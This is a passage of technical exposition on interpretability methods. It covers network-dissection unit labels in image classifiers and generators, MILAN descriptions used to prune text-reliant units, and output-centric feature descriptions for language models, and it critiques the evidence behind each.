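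Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much accuracy on a class fell when each was removed, and read the labels afterwards. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The loss of accuracy shows that the network relies on a few units for each class, but it does not support the labels, because it would have been the same if every label had been wrong. The evidence for the labels is that they make sense for a ski resort. But it is easy to find such a fit after the fact, since trees and houses would also make sense for a village, a park or a campsite. A direct test would pick units by label, for example everything labelled "snow" or "mountain", and predict which classes will lose accuracy when they are removed.

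One of their results does connect labels with importance across the whole layer. Units among the four most important for many classes matched their concepts better, by IoU, than units that were important for one class or none. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that units with a high IoU tend to contribute a little to many classes. A classifier unit accurately labeled "tree" may therefore help to recognize dozens of scenes, and the label does not identify those scenes.

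### Switching units on and off in an image generator

In an image generator, a unit activates before the picture exists, so a unit labelled "tree" cannot be detecting trees in it. The label means that trees tend to appear in the part of the finished picture where the unit was active. But the unit could be active wherever the generator draws trees without helping to draw them.

Bau and colleagues tested this on a generator that produces pictures of churches. This time they used the labels to choose the units, ranking the 512 units of one layer by their IoU with trees and setting the 20 best matches to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and walls and windows that the trees had hidden became visible.

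They also forced the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors to a high activation at a chosen position. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, particularly where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. Almost no doors appeared on trees or in the sky. Later layers evidently combine these units' activations with information about the surroundings, so "door" describes what the units contribute but not when a door appears.

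This is better evidence for the labels than the ski-resort result, because the labels predicted what would change before anyone had measured a unit's effect. But it is evidence about groups of units, since several of the 20 tree units could be mislabeled without changing the result much. Nearly half of the tree area remained after their removal, so other units must also help to draw trees. In a similar generator trained on kitchens, a unit that matched windows was inactive in some pictures with large windows.

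### MILAN's two experiments

In two experiments in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN descriptions to choose which units to remove. These descriptions are short phrases that MILAN's captioner writes from the images that most activate a unit.

In the first experiment, they described every unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and scored the descriptions in seven ways. Four of the scores were counts of nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The other three measured the description's length, its grammatical complexity and the greatest difference in meaning between any two of its words. For each score, they removed units in order of that score, 2% at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing units in five random orders.

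Accuracy fell fastest when units were removed starting with those whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, such as units for colours or for positions relative to an object. Starting with units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, reduced accuracy more slowly than removing units in random order.

Nobody had measured the importance of these units beforehand, so the descriptions must contain some information about it. That information may be little more than the unit's layer. Units described with adjectives are most common in early layers, and Morcos and colleagues had found that removing early units does more damage in all three of their networks. Units whose descriptions contain very different words are most common in late layers. The random orders drew units from the whole network, so they do not control for layer, and removing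 random units from the same layers would be a better comparison. The experiment also depends on the kinds of words in the descriptions, not on whether the descriptions are correct. A unit described as "blue lines" would get the same score even if it responded to green lines.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried to repair a network that had learned to rely on text. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. When the test images had random, usually wrong, class names in the corner, the network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of test images without misleading text.

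They then used the descriptions to find the units responsible:

1. Select every unit whose description contains "text", "word" or "letter". This gave 300 of the 1,024 units they examined.
2. Remove each of these units alone and measure the change in accuracy on validation images, which had correct captions like the training images.
3. Remove the units one after another, starting with the one whose removal had done the least harm.

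Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. However, Hernandez and colleagues chose that number by measuring accuracy on those same images, which someone repairing a real network would not have. When they used the validation images to decide where to stop, they removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

The researchers also ranked the units by measured importance, so the gain could have come from the ranking alone. When they ranked all the units in the same way without using descriptions, accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the descriptions account for most of the improvement. But the descriptions alone would not have been enough, because they put 300 units in one group and do not identify which of these the network can do without. Removing 8 or 13 text units at random would have shown how much the ranking added.

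The gains are also modest. The test set has 1,000 images, so 3.1 points is 31 images, and the experiment used one trained network. Even with 13 units removed, the network was about 6 points less accurate than it was on images without misleading text. Still, this is the clearest case of labels for a classifier's units leading to a useful change, and the label "text" only had to be roughly right for the group.

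In a smaller example, Hernandez and colleagues used a unit's description and outgoing weights to make a network misclassify a photograph. The unit, in the ImageNet ResNet-18, had a description that mentioned both animals and vehicles, and its outgoing weights strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". This suggested that adding a vehicle to an image might lead the network to choose one of those classes. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian.

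### Descriptions of a language model's output

The descriptions that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for language-model neurons are also based only on what activates the neuron. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of what such descriptions leave out. One feature activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model produce more text about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on the activating text, or only on the effect of amplification, would miss this.

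They propose two ways of describing the output side. Both produce a list of tokens, from which GPT-4o mini writes a description.

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The 50 highest and 50 lowest scores show which tokens the feature would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly. This takes a single calculation and no input text.
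- **TokenChange** runs 32 random excerpts through the model, forces the feature to a high activation, and records the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

Only TokenChange intervenes in the model. VocabProj ignores how later layers change the feature's contribution, which is probably why it works poorly in early layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description matched both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the first test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher mean activation. In the second test, they amplified the feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same with two random features. A language model then read the description and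 guessed which of the three sets of texts belonged to it, so random guessing would be right one time in three.

These tests covered about 12,000 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from four language models. Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the best single method was 6 to 10 points. The output test was harder for features in the model's MLP layers, where even the best descriptions scored only 45 to 50.

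To see what the output side adds, they read pairs of descriptions for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| similar | 41% |
| different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| the output description is more general | 23% |
| no clear relation | 13% |

For one feature in the second group, the activating text suggested political events and milestones, and the output tokens suggested days, weeks and months. In more than half of the cases, the output description would therefore give a reader information that the input description did not.

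Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Researchers usually call an autoencoder feature dead if it never activates on the probe text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for such features from the tokens and descriptions that their methods gave. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the revived features needed only a start marker and one token, so the probe text had apparently just lacked the right beginning.

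A description that is far too broad can pass the input test, because the activating sentences only have to activate the feature more strongly on average than the neutral ones. The output test forces a feature to a high value in text where it would normally be inactive, so it shows what the feature can do, not necessarily what it does. The methods also work only for features that words can express, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. Results for single features are noisy, but the averages point in the same direction as earlier findings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons described by GPT-4 lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues, who found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and one based on intervention.

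The method in *From Input to Output* avoids some of these problems by intervening only in text where the feature is active and measuring how the logits change. It also adjusts the strength of the intervention for each feature, because the same change has very different effects in different layers. In early layers, the tokens from a projection like VocabProj often resemble the tokens that activated the feature, so a description based on them may only repeat what activates it.

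Other recent methods combine input and output evidence in different ways. *Circuit Insights* (2025) has a language model merge the tokens that activate a feature with those it promotes or suppresses, and lets the model ignore promoted tokens that do not fit together. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and the continuations it contributes to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which labels the features that contributed to a particular answer, instructs the model to treat activating text as the main evidence because output tokens can be noisy. But if the promoted tokens form a tight cluster, such as a single city, the label should name that city rather than a broader category. Under this rule, a feature that activates on text about European capitals but promotes only "Paris" would be labeled "Paris", which describes its effect correctly but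 is too narrow for its inputs.
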